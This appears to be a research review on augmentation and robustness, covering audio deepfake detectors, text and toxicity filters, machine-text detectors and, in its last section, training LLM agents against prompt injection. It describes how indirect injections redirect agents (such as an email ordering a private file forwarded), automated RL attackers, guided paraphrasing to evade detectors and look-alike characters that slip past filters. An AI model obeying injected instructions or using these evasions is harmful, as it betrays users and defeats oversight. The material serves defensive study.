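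On ASVspoof 2019, conventional compression raises the RawBoost detector's error by 0.6 points and AASIST's by 12.3. Under neural codecs, the increases are 5.5 and 6.7 points, and AASIST has the lower error. This pattern fits what RawBoost simulates, since its filters and clicks are more like faults in a transmission line than a network rebuilding the waveform. But AASIST has a different architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RawBoost.

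Both detectors do far worse on the other two collections even without compression. A detector with an EER of 39% or 44% on unaltered speech is already close to chance, so it has little accuracy left to lose. AASIST's error on Fake-or-Real falls by 20 points under neural codecs, perhaps because the codecs remove a difference in recording quality that was misleading it.

### Why labelling codec speech as fake backfires

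Many generators that use neural codecs are proprietary, so researchers can't easily collect their output for training. A common substitute is real speech passed through a neural codec and labeled "fake", on the reasoning that it shares its final step, the decoder, with generated speech. Three of the seven detectors were trained this way.

The method does help with generated speech. XLS-R-2B, one of the three, has an equal error rate of 3.67% on codec-generated speech in the CodecFake+ benchmark, compared with 42.23% for AASIST. But a real person's voice message sent through a neural codec carries the same traces that the detector has learned to treat as fake.

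On ASVspoof 2019, the three detectors trained with codec speech labelled fake have an average equal error rate (EER) of 1.6%, and the four others average 1.5%. Under neural codecs, the averages rise to 25.8% for the three and 7.5% for the four. In the most extreme case, the EER of XLS-R-2B on Fake-or-Real rises from 1.01% to 51.2%.

An EER of 51.2% means the detector's scores no longer separate real speech from fake. If compression had shifted every score toward fake by the same amount, the EER would not have changed, because it is computed at whatever threshold makes the two error rates equal. The codec's traces must therefore be masking the other cues the detector uses. A deployed detector usually has a fixed threshold, so it might also flag nearly all compressed calls as fake. Abdullah and colleagues write that detectors often misclassify compressed real speech, but EERs alone don't show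 how often.

### Applying codecs to both classes

Abdullah and colleagues' own detector, PCL-NET, learns from codec copies of both real and fake speech, and each copy keeps its original label. The presence of codec traces then says nothing about the answer. PCL-NET also uses a consistency loss. For each training recording, the network computes an internal representation z of the original and z′ of the compressed copy, and training minimises

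$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z_i-z_i'\rVert_1,\qquad \lambda=0.7$$

L_class is the ordinary classification loss on both versions, and N is the number of recordings. The second term pushes the two representations together, much as AugMix's divergence term does for label probabilities. Alone, it would let the network give every recording the same representation, but the classification loss prevents that.

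The headline result is a fall in average EER from 28.67% to 12.77%. The higher figure is the average for the seven published detectors. PCL-NET's own network, trained only on uncompressed speech, averages 24.1% under neural codecs, which is a fairer starting point. Its results in percent are as follows:

| Test collection | Original speech, no codecs in training | Original speech, seven codecs in training | Neural codecs, no codecs in training | Neural codecs, seven codecs in training |
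|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.34 | 1.13 | 6.92 | 5.15 |
| In-the-Wild | 8.28 | 18.04 | 23.53 | 23.44 |
| Fake-or-Real | 11.35 | 2.24 | 41.93 | 9.82 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from Fake-or-Real, where the error on uncompressed speech also drops sharply. On In-the-Wild, training with codecs doesn't reduce the error on compressed speech and more than doubles it on uncompressed speech. The starting network was trained with neither codec copies nor the consistency loss, so the comparison can't show how much the consistency loss contributes.

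All seven test codecs were also used in training, so 12.77% measures performance on new recordings with familiar alterations. Abdullah and colleagues also trained versions on a single codec each, so the effect on the six codecs each version had not seen can be calculated. Averaged over the three collections, the error on those six falls by between 1.5 points (after training on a codec called DAC) and 5.9 points (after BigCodec), compared with 11.3 points after training on all seven. Robustness to one neural codec therefore carries over to others, but 12.77% is too optimistic for a new codec.

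The improvement also carries over in part to conventional codecs, which PCL-NET did not train on. At the lowest bit rate, its error falls from 35.8% to 7.4% on Fake-or-Real but rises from 25.1% to 25.6% on In-the-Wild.

Codec augmentation has a mixed effect on the detection of codec-generated speech. Training with all seven codecs raises the equal error rate (EER) on CodecFake+ from 21.8% to 31.3%, but lowers it on a second benchmark from 29.4% to 23.1%. XLS-R-2B has an EER under 4% on both. Whether applying a codec preserves a clip's label depends on the detector's purpose. A detector that must accept compressed calls from real people has to ignore codec traces, but one that must catch generators that use codecs can treat those traces as evidence.

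### Other unseen conditions

Whether compression makes detection difficult depends heavily on the format and bit rate. Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested four existing detectors under 15 edits, with equal numbers of real and fake recordings. Accuracy was at least 93% for ten edits, including MP3, background noise and frequency filters. It was between 55% and 75% for the other five: Opus, the neural codec EnCodec, pitch shifts, time stretching and quantisation (rounding the sample values). A developer who tested only with MP3 would wrongly conclude that compression was harmless. The MP3 result could also change with the bit rate, since XLS-R-2B's error on Fake-or-Real was 1.1% at the highest conventional bit rate Abdullah and colleagues tested and 35.7% at the lowest.

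Li and colleagues also built ROGUE, a system in which a language model chooses which detectors to run on each recording. During training, a second component applies edits and learns to favour those that cause the most mistakes. ROGUE reached 67% to 79% accuracy on the five hard edits, a few percentage points higher than the best single detector for each edit.

Li and colleagues then left out one edit at a time from training. Average accuracy fell from 74% to 68% without EnCodec and did not change without quantisation. The 74% matches ROGUE's average over the five hard edits. If this is the average they measured, even a fall to chance on EnCodec would explain only about three of the six points lost, so training on EnCodec would also have helped with other edits. They report only averages, so the accuracy on each omitted edit is unknown.

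Combinations of audio conditions can be much harder for detectors than single ones. Lysikova, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing*, tested nine detectors on Russian speech from 37 generators. They simulated rooms, background noise and eight conventional codecs, alone and in sequence. The table gives EERs in percent for five of the detectors.

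| Detector | Clean | MP3 | Noise | Reverberation | Reverberation and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCM-ADD | 14.3 | 18.7 | 29.2 | 45.6 | 51.1 |
| Arena-1B | 18.8 | 19.1 | 44.6 | 48.2 | 48.6 |
| Arena-500M | 19.9 | 17.1 | 36.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 29.2 | 33.1 | 36.5 |
| Res2TCNGuard | 37.3 | 32.2 | 33.0 | 33.2 | 32.4 |

Of the nine finished detectors that Lysikova and colleagues compared, TCM-ADD is the best on clean speech but no better than chance when reverberation and noise are combined. Res2TCNGuard is the worst on clean speech but the best under that combination, mainly because its error hardly changes. It appears to improve slightly, probably because of the choice of recordings, since each altered condition used its own sample of 3,000. The detectors differ in design and training data, so the results show how unreliable a clean-speech score is but not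 which edits to the training data would have helped.

Some developers train on worst-case perturbations instead of random edits. In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) run five steps of PGD on the spectrogram, only within a chosen band of frequencies. They cite evidence that neural speech generators leave traces mostly between 4,000 and 8,000 hertz, the range that many telephone codecs remove. They aim to stop the detector from depending on these traces without disturbing the rest of the recording.

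Their detector has an average EER of 1.51% on three benchmarks and 3.91% to 5.65% on five languages it was not trained on. These figures are far lower than those in Abdullah and colleagues' tests, but the detector also builds on Whisper, a speech model pre-trained on 680,000 hours of audio, and adds a new component that adjusts how much it compresses each recording's features. The overall scores therefore don't show how much the perturbations contributed.

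## What does augmentation buy for text classifiers and filters?

Training a text classifier on sentences altered by an attack usually helps against that attack and sometimes against others, but an attacker who searches for words that fool the classifier can still succeed much of the time. Look-alike letters and invisible characters are simpler to deal with because software can restore the ordinary text before classification, but it can't reverse synonyms and paraphrases this way.

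### One sentence altered six ways

An attacker can change a pixel value by one level in 255, but can't change a word by a similarly tiny amount. The attacker therefore has to search among whole replacements instead of following a gradient in small steps. If ten words in a review each have five possible synonyms, the review has 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million. A small edit can also reverse the correct label, as when two extra letters turn "Perfect performance by the actor" into "Imperfect performance by the actor".

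The first of these sentences is an example from *TextAttack*. A classifier built on BERT, a language model often adapted to such tasks, labeled it positive with 99% confidence. With "perfect" changed to "spotless", the classifier labeled the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

| Edit | Altered sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | Perfcet performance by the actor | two letters trade places |
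| Leetspeak | P3rfect performance by the actor | a digit replaces a letter |
| Look-alike letter | Pеrfect performance by the actor | the first "e" is Cyrillic |
| Zero-width character | Per​fect performance by the actor | an invisible character follows "Per" |
| Word substitution | Spotless performance by the actor | a synonym replaces a word |
| Paraphrase | The actor did not put a foot wrong | the whole sentence is new |

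Edits that readers can't see may greatly change the model's input. A tokenizer splits text into units from a fixed vocabulary, mostly common words and fragments of words, and the model receives only the number of each unit. "Perfect" may be a single unit. If a Cyrillic "е" replaces a Latin "e", the word no longer matches that unit, so the tokenizer splits it into several fragments that rarely appeared in this order in the model's training data.

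Papakipos and Bitton point out that most edits in nlpaug and TextAttack work on words, while AugLy has many that work on characters. A developer who uses only one library may therefore leave out most word-level or most character-level edits.

### How TextAttack builds attacks and training data

Two of TextAttack's ready-made attacks, DeepWordBug and TextFooler, have the same goal (any wrong label) and search method but different transformations and constraints. DeepWordBug inserts, deletes, swaps or substitutes characters, and its constraint limits the number of changes. TextFooler replaces a word with one that has a similar vector. Its constraints require the new word to have the same part of speech as the original, and both the new word and the new sentence to have high similarity scores with the originals.

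The shared search works as follows:

1. Rank the words by their importance to the current prediction.
2. Generate replacements for the most important word and discard those that break a constraint.
3. Keep the replacement that most lowers the score of the correct label.
4. Stop if the prediction has changed. Otherwise, move to the next word.

Developers can use the same components for training. Besides random augmentation, TextAttack offers adversarial training. It first trains the model on clean text, then replaces each training text with an attacked version, and repeats the attack periodically as the model changes. This approximates the min-max objective, though the examples become partly outdated between attacks.

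### What random edits achieve

Wei and Zou (2019) proposed "easy data augmentation" (EDA), which randomly replaces words with synonyms, inserts synonyms at random positions, swaps pairs of words, or deletes words. For a sentence of *l* words, EDA makes *n* = α*l* replacements, insertions or swaps, or deletes each word with probability α. Wei and Zou recommend α = 0.05 and 16 altered copies per sentence for a training set of 500 examples, and α = 0.1 and four copies for 5,000 or more.

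Across five classification tasks and two kinds of network, EDA raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training examples, but only from 87.8% to 88.6% with the full datasets. The EDA paper expects little improvement for pre-trained models such as BERT. It did not test any attacks, so these results concern clean accuracy only.

Such gains may not require synonyms. In *AEDA*, Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) only inserted random punctuation marks, and their models beat those trained with EDA on all five datasets.

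To check whether their edits preserved labels, Wei and Zou compared a trained network's outputs for original and altered sentences. The outputs were close, but they could also be close if the network missed a real change in meaning. One of their examples changes "a sad, superior human comedy" to "a lamentable, superior human comedy", which sounds much less like praise.

### Training on attacks and mixing examples

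Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, combined generated attacks with Mixup in a method called AMDA. It attacks a trained model and adds the successful altered texts to the training set with their original labels. It then blends pairs of texts from this larger set. Words can't be averaged, so AMDA averages the network's internal representations h at one of its upper layers, along with the labels:

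$$\hat h=\lambda h_i+(1-\lambda)h_j,\qquad \hat y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A pair may contain two original texts, two attacked ones, or one of each. Training minimises the usual loss on the unblended texts plus a second loss on the blends. *Adapters Mixup* (2024) points out that when an original is blended with its attacked copy, setting λ to 0 or 1 gives ordinary training on one or the other.

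Si and colleagues tested two attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, that search for synonyms that make the classifier err. PWWS takes its synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. The table shows percentage accuracy under attack. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, while IMDB contains whole reviews. RoBERTa is a model similar to BERT. The mixing method in this test blends one vector per text.

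| Training | BERT, SST-2, PWWS | BERT, SST-2, TextFooler | RoBERTa, IMDB, PWWS | RoBERTa, IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.8 | 3.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Generated attacks | 27.2 | 9.0 | 24.8 | 12.5 |
| Mixing | 22.5 | 4.6 | 41.4 | 22.3 |
| Both (AMDA) | 31.5 | 17.4 | 55.1 | 49.2 |

AMDA did best in every column and kept clean accuracy within one point of ordinary training. But the attacks still fooled the models on about half or more of the texts. Training also used examples from the same attack as the test, so the results show robustness to new examples from a familiar attack.

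Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Ordinary RoBERTa models that differed only in their random seed scored between 16.0% and 27.5% on IMDB under PWWS, so the drop from 28.1% to 24.8% is weak evidence of a real difference.

Si and colleagues also show how much the choice of test matters. They attacked a BERT model on IMDB with TextFooler, which lowered its accuracy to 3.5%, and saved the altered reviews. A second BERT, trained the same way with a different random seed, classified 76.6% of the saved reviews correctly, but its accuracy fell to 1.6% when they ran TextFooler on it directly. Saved examples can therefore make a retrained model look robust even without any added defence.

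### When one kind of edit meets another

*TextAttack* reports a small test of whether robustness carries over between character changes and word changes. Its developers trained an LSTM, an older type of language network, on 3,000 sentences from SST-2. The table gives the LSTM's accuracy in percent under four attacks, including Pruthi, named after its designer, and BAE, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words.

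| Training | Clean | DeepWordBug (characters) | Pruthi (characters) | TextFooler (words) | BAE (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3 | 23.5 | 59.0 | 2.2 | 25.5 |
| DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | 73.2 | 44.7 | 58.3 | 13.4 | 32.8 |
| TextFooler, 20 epochs | 61.9 | 40.1 | 52.6 | 29.6 | 39.4 |

Training on character edits raised accuracy under TextFooler, which edits words, by 11 points. Training on word edits raised accuracy under DeepWordBug, which edits characters, by almost 17 points. But training against one attack does not always help against another of the same type. DeepWordBug training did not raise accuracy under the Pruthi attack, which also edits characters.

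The TextFooler-trained network also lost 15 points of clean accuracy. A classifier that labeled every sentence positive would score about 50% on clean text and under every attack, and this network scored lower than that under three of the four attacks. Some of the network's apparent robustness may come from responding less to the text in general.

Augmentation looks more promising against stronger versions of the edits used in training. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) tested filters on toxic text disguised with varying numbers of rules. Apart from training on all the data, training on texts disguised with two rules each gave the best overall results, including on texts disguised with more rules. Models trained on both plain and disguised text generally did better than those trained on only one.

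### How often word swaps break the label

Testing and adversarial training both assume that a substituted word leaves the correct label unchanged, which isn't always true.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues examined two leading synonym attacks and found that the altered texts often did not keep their meaning and that 38% of the alterations introduced grammatical errors. They needed much stricter similarity limits to match human judgement. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers tended to disagree that the new words preserved the meaning, for every attack tested, whether or not they saw the context.

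One cause is that dictionaries list synonyms for every sense of a word. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) finds that attacks using WordNet ignore which sense a word has in the sentence, and that the usual similarity checks let many invalid swaps through. EDA's sample sentences include the same mistake, with "back roads" becoming "backward road".

These studies do not give a single rate of broken labels. The 38% figure does not measure this, because a review with a grammatical error can still be positive. A change in meaning can also leave the label correct. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) give the example "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles". Their attack changed "observations" to "terms", and the new sentence makes little sense but is just as insulting.

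The AMDA results are harder to interpret because an attack can change a text enough to make its original label wrong. On IMDB, PWWS replaced an average of 37% of the words when attacking an ordinary RoBERTa and 60% when attacking one version trained with AMDA. Si and colleagues take the higher figure as a further sign of robustness, but a review with 60% of its words replaced may well need a different label.

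### Cleaning the text first

Character normalisation replaces unusual characters with ordinary ones before the tokenizer runs. Different edits need different steps:

- Deleting zero-width characters rejoins the words they split.
- NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure, turns variants such as full-width or decorative letters into plain ones.
- A table of look-alikes replaces, for example, a Cyrillic "а" with a Latin "a". NFKC leaves the Cyrillic letter alone because it belongs to a different alphabet.
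- Collapsing repeated spaces removes extra gaps between words.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) tested a RoBERTa detector of machine-written text. Replacing 20% of characters with look-alikes let 41% of the texts escape detection. NFKC normalization made no difference, but a table of look-alike characters reduced the share that escaped to 2%.

A larger table of look-alike characters can do more harm to clean text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) compared a table of 47 pairs with Unicode's full list, which has 1,861 mappings to basic characters. The full list altered 15% of clean documents, while the small table altered 3%. The full list also made four of nine detectors flag more human writing. One reason is that it can turn a look-alike of capital "I" into a lowercase "l".

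Leetspeak is harder to reverse because digits also have ordinary uses. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a filter for game chat that changes 3 to "e" and 5 to "s", both when preparing training data and when classifying messages. This restores disguised insults, but it would also turn "5 players" into "s players".

A fixed table is not enough to handle typos. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) places a word recogniser, a network that guesses the intended words, in front of a BERT sentiment classifier. A single well-chosen character edit reduced the classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. The word recogniser restored it to 75%, a better result than either adversarial training or standard spell checkers achieved.

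Cleaning the input text can help even when the model has trained on the edits being removed. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained a Polish safety filter on text with typos, leetspeak, look-alike characters and altered accents. Adding a normaliser at prediction time raised the filter's macro F1, which combines missed and false detections and averages over categories, by 6.9 points on disguised text. It also prevented two thirds of the changes that the disguises caused in the filter's predictions. The researchers had applied the disguises themselves, so the normaliser was reversing known edits.

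### Toxicity filters

Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared defences for filters trained on Jigsaw, which contains human comments, and ToxiGen, which contains statements generated by a language model. Their attack moves word vectors along the gradient, then substitutes the nearest real words. It succeeded on 33% to 69% of texts, depending on the filter. They then tested each defence on the successful attacks, so the undefended filters score about zero.

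The table compares augmentation with attacked texts and adversarial training on word vectors, in percent accuracy.

| Filter | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, augmentation | Attacked, augmentation | Attacked, vector training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9 | 88.7 | 65.8 | 42.7 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5 | 83.6 | 59.1 | 69.0 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3 | 82.9 | 45.3 | 35.0 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2 | 86.5 | 58.9 | 38.7 |

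Augmentation does not reduce clean accuracy on ToxiGen but reduces it by 6 to 11 points on Jigsaw. Only 7.9% of the Jigsaw test comments are toxic, so a filter that never flagged anything would be 92.1% accurate, which is higher than either augmented filter.

The gains under attack are also uncertain, because Furniturewala and Zubiaga appear to have tested the retrained filters on texts made to fool the original ones. Si and colleagues' experiment with random seeds shows that retraining alone can produce a large gain on such a test.

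Test results for newer filters can also mix edits seen in training with new ones. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a Russian and English safety filter whose training data included 38,729 texts disguised in eight ways, such as leetspeak, zero-width characters and the wrong keyboard layout. Of the edits used to test the filter, only lowercase, uppercase and informal rewriting had not been used in training.

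### Detectors of machine-written text

Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shill and Nandi tested both types. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts that four of their detectors caught, at a threshold that flags 1% of unedited human texts.

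| Detector | Unedited | Look-alikes | Zero-width | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars (predictability) | 74 | 16 | 80 | 30 | 68 |
| Log-likelihood (predictability) | 21 | 11 | 95 | 9 | 6 |
| RADAR (trained) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 21 |
| RoBERTa (trained) | 23 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 19 |

The high detection rates for text with zero-width characters are misleading because some detectors also flag human text that contains them. The log-likelihood detector flagged 98% of such human texts, and Binoculars flagged 62%. Tests that edit only machine-written text don't reveal these false positives. Deleting the invisible characters returned all nine detectors to almost exactly their original detection rates.

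RADAR was trained against a paraphrasing model, so look-alike and zero-width characters test it on a family of attacks absent from its training. It loses only three points under paraphrase but catches nothing when the text contains either kind of character. Other trained detectors can do better, as in *CEAID* (2025), where detectors fine-tuned for Central European languages mostly withstood look-alike letters.

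Synonym substitution is a more lasting problem because cleaning the text cannot restore the original words. Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, which cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%. Distorted meaning matters less in detecting machine-written text than in sentiment analysis, because a machine still wrote the rest of the text.

Results for paraphrasing depend on who or what rewrites the text. According to the summary in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paraphrasing model called DIPPER cut the accuracy of an early detector, DetectGPT, from 70.3% to 4.6%. Shill and Nandi also used DIPPER, but the detector Binoculars lost only six points. They suggest that DIPPER leaves recognisable traces of its own.

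Creanga and Dinu's detector still caught 95% of texts after a language model had rewritten them three times to sound more human, but at the same threshold it also flagged 76.3% of abstracts written by people.

A detector that withstands one kind of paraphrase may fail on another, and the more effective kind can differ between detectors. In *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), translating text into another language and back fooled a fine-tuned GPT-2 detector 1.3% of the time, while rewriting fooled it 30.0% of the time. For Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable text is, translation succeeded 37.5% of the time and rewriting 11.0%.

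Paraphrases designed to evade detection are much harder to catch. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) describes an attack that uses a detector's scores to guide the rewriting. RADAR did well against simple and repeated paraphrasing, but the guided attack significantly reduced its detection rate. Guidance from one detector also helped evade others, so the attacker did not need access to the target detector. Shill and Nandi cite a paraphraser trained by reinforcement learning that reduced average detection to 0.1% at a 1% false-positive rate.

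More varied training data can still help. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports that adding domain-specific data made its detector significantly more robust across 11 edits, although paraphrase still lowered its performance. Another approach is to store a language model's outputs and search them for a close match to the suspect text. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a test with 15 million stored outputs, in which this method caught 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts with 1% false positives. The method works only if the company that runs the model keeps the outputs and makes them searchable.

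## Does training language models on varied attacks protect them from new ones?

Training a language model on attacks can make it much harder to manipulate, even with attacks missing from its training data. But a larger collection of attacks is not always better, because thousands of them may rely on the same few tricks. The clearest evidence for this comes from a small test on two small models. Larger commercial models have become much more resistant, but they still sometimes fail when an attacker can keep trying.

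### From labels to behaviour

A toxicity filter returns a label, so developers can alter a training comment and keep its label. A language model that follows instructions writes text or takes actions, and usually no single answer is right, so developers train it to treat an altered input as it would treat the original. The altered input may be a harmful request rewritten to get past the model's refusals, which researchers call a jailbreak, or an ordinary document with a hidden instruction.

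Hiding such an instruction is called prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise today's emails, and one email tells the assistant to forward a private file to a stranger. The assistant may obey because it receives the request and the emails as one stream of text, and language models cannot reliably tell instructions from data. Researchers call an injection indirect when it arrives through outside material, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output. It is most dangerous for agents, which are models that can send messages, run code or make payments.

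A model can safely refuse a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker, but He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that refusing is a poor response to a prompt injection. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an injected instruction, the user still wants the summary, so the agent has to ignore that instruction and use the rest of the email. He, Wang and colleagues therefore measure the attack success rate along with how often the agent completes the user's task, both under attack and without one.

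### More attacks, weaker defence

Developers often harden an agent by running an automated attacker against it, saving the injections that work, and training the agent on them. He and colleagues tested whether a more successful attacker produces better training data. They used two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, both language models trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for each injection that works.

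Each attacker trained for 250 steps on 560 simulated agent tasks from AgentDyn. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and supplied 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and supplied 4,282.

He and colleagues then retrained the model on each collection and tested it on 40 tasks from another benchmark, AgentDojo, using three attacks not used in training. ChatInject uses prewritten injections that imitate chat formatting. TAP and Genetic use a second language model to rewrite an injection up to about 250 times per task, guided by how close each version came to working.

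The table gives the highest success rate, in percent, among the three attacks. "Imitation" trains the model to copy its own actions on clean versions of the tasks. "Reward" lets the model act and rewards it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. The last column is for attacks that PIPETTE's own attacker collected.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
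|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

PISmith's larger collections produced the weaker model in three of the four cases. But Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* notes that each task counts for 2.5 points, so the largest gap is 19 failures against 11. The other gaps are one or two tasks, and in one of them the larger collection produced the stronger model. If two models were equally vulnerable and the tasks were independent, chance would produce a gap of eight or more tasks about 8% of the time.

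The largest gap may have another cause. The Qwen model trained with rewards on PISmith's attacks also completed more clean tasks than its counterpart (60.8% against 54.6%), so it may have followed more injected instructions partly because it completed more tasks in general. The results are fairly good evidence that extra successful attacks brought no clear benefit, and weaker evidence that they did harm.

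The 40 tasks were also unusually vulnerable, because He and colleagues chose ones where simple attacks had already worked against the undefended Qwen3-4B. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how often attacks succeed in general.

### Many rewordings of a few strategies

He et al. think both attackers got stuck on a few strategies, such as claiming the user's task is already finished. An attacker that finds a working strategy can keep earning rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both attackers have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to changes in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

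To measure variety of strategy, He and colleagues first ask a language model to describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turn the descriptions into vectors, the columns of a matrix X, and look for a small set of strategies that can rebuild them:

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}$$

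Each of the 32 columns of D represents a strategy, and Γ records how much of each strategy goes into each description. The first term is small when the strategies rebuild the descriptions accurately. The second term, weighted by α, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in Γ. It pushes most entries to zero, so each description uses only a few strategies.

Another language model then grades how fully the known strategies explain a new injection, giving an explainability score (ES) from 0 to 1. A reworded version of an old trick should score near 1, and a new trick near 0.

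He and colleagues used this score to measure how well each collection covered the ChatInject attacks, which none of the attackers had seen. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, while PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the early rounds. PIPETTE's attacker reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B.

PIPETTE's attacker does this by earning an extra reward for coverage:

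$$r_{\text{cov}}=\Phi_{\text{adv}}\,(1-\mathrm{ES})$$

Φ_adv is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails. A working injection with a score of 0.9 earns 0.1, and one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed injection earns nothing, even if it is novel. Every 25 steps, PIPETTE rebuilds the list of strategies from its earlier records and new injections that scored below 0.5, so a new trick loses its bonus once it has become familiar.

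Training on PIPETTE's collection gave the lowest attack success rate in all four cases. That collection was also the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, so coverage isn't the only difference. But PISmith's collection was nearly as large, and reward training on it left 19 of the 40 tasks vulnerable, compared with eight for PIPETTE's. This suggests that coverage explains the result better than size does.

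PIPETTE's attacker also practised on 12 tasks per step, against four for each of the others, which may have helped it find more strategies. He and colleagues have not checked the grader against human judgement, and they do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the weaker defences. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another automated attacker, recommends that testers report how many kinds of technique their successful injections cover. It leaves for future work the question of whether its collection makes models more robust than other collections do.

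### Keeping the agent useful

Training on attacks can teach an agent to stop before finishing its task. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of clean tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40.2% to 15.5%, while reward training cut it to 29.9%. An agent that ignores the injection but stops halfway gets zero reward, just like one that obeys the attacker, so the reward doesn't show which steps were wrong.

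PIPETTE adds two things to reward training. The agent learns to make two checks in writing before it acts: whether the latest document contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. PIPETTE also scores each token, or unit of text, that the agent writes:

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H',z^+,y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H',z^-,y_{<j})}$$

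Here π_θ is the probability the model gives to token y_j, given the preceding tokens. H′ is everything the agent has read and done so far, including the injection. The note z⁺ points out the injection and tells the agent to ignore it, while z⁻ tells the agent to obey it. Developers can write these notes because they put the injection there themselves.

Suppose the agent begins a command to forward the private file, and its next token has a probability of 2% with the first note and 40% with the second. The score is ln(0.02/0.40), or about −3. PIPETTE subtracts the batch average, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and multiplies it by 0.1, so the penalty for one token is at most 0.2. Tokens that continue the summary tend to get a small bonus.

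The table shows what each part contributes on Qwen3-4B, in percent. The attack is ChatInject, on 420 tasks.

| Training | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 31.9 | 61.9 |
| Reward for the outcome | 3.6 | 45.5 | 59.8 |
| With the two checks | 2.4 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| With the checks and token scores | 1.4 | 58.1 | 64.9 |

Most of the protection comes from training on PIPETTE's attacks with the simple reward, while the checks mainly help the agent finish its work. The number of clean tasks completed (last column) ranges from 58 to 63 out of 97. This shows that usefulness didn't collapse, but the sample is too small to show that PIPETTE improved it.

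A separate filter can block attacks and still be a poor defence. PromptGuard, which discards any document it flags, let 0.2% of ChatInject attacks through on Qwen3-4B, fewer than PIPETTE did. But the agent completed 16.2% of the users' tasks, because the filter also discarded information the agent needed.

### Fixed attacks and persistent ones

PIPETTE reduced the average success rate of five types of prewritten attack on AgentDojo from 33.3% to 0.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 13.5% to 0.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The two searches are a harder test because they keep rewriting their injections. The table shows their success rates in percent on the 40 vulnerable tasks. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier defences that also retrain the model.

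| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | none | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | its built-in training | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD both keep the average success rate of prewritten attacks on AgentDojo below 1%, but the Genetic attack succeeds on 12.5% of the 40 tasks against Meta-SecAlign and 30% against SecOPD. The choice of tasks accounts for some of the difference between the prewritten attacks and Genetic, but a near-zero score on prewritten attacks is still weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who can keep trying.

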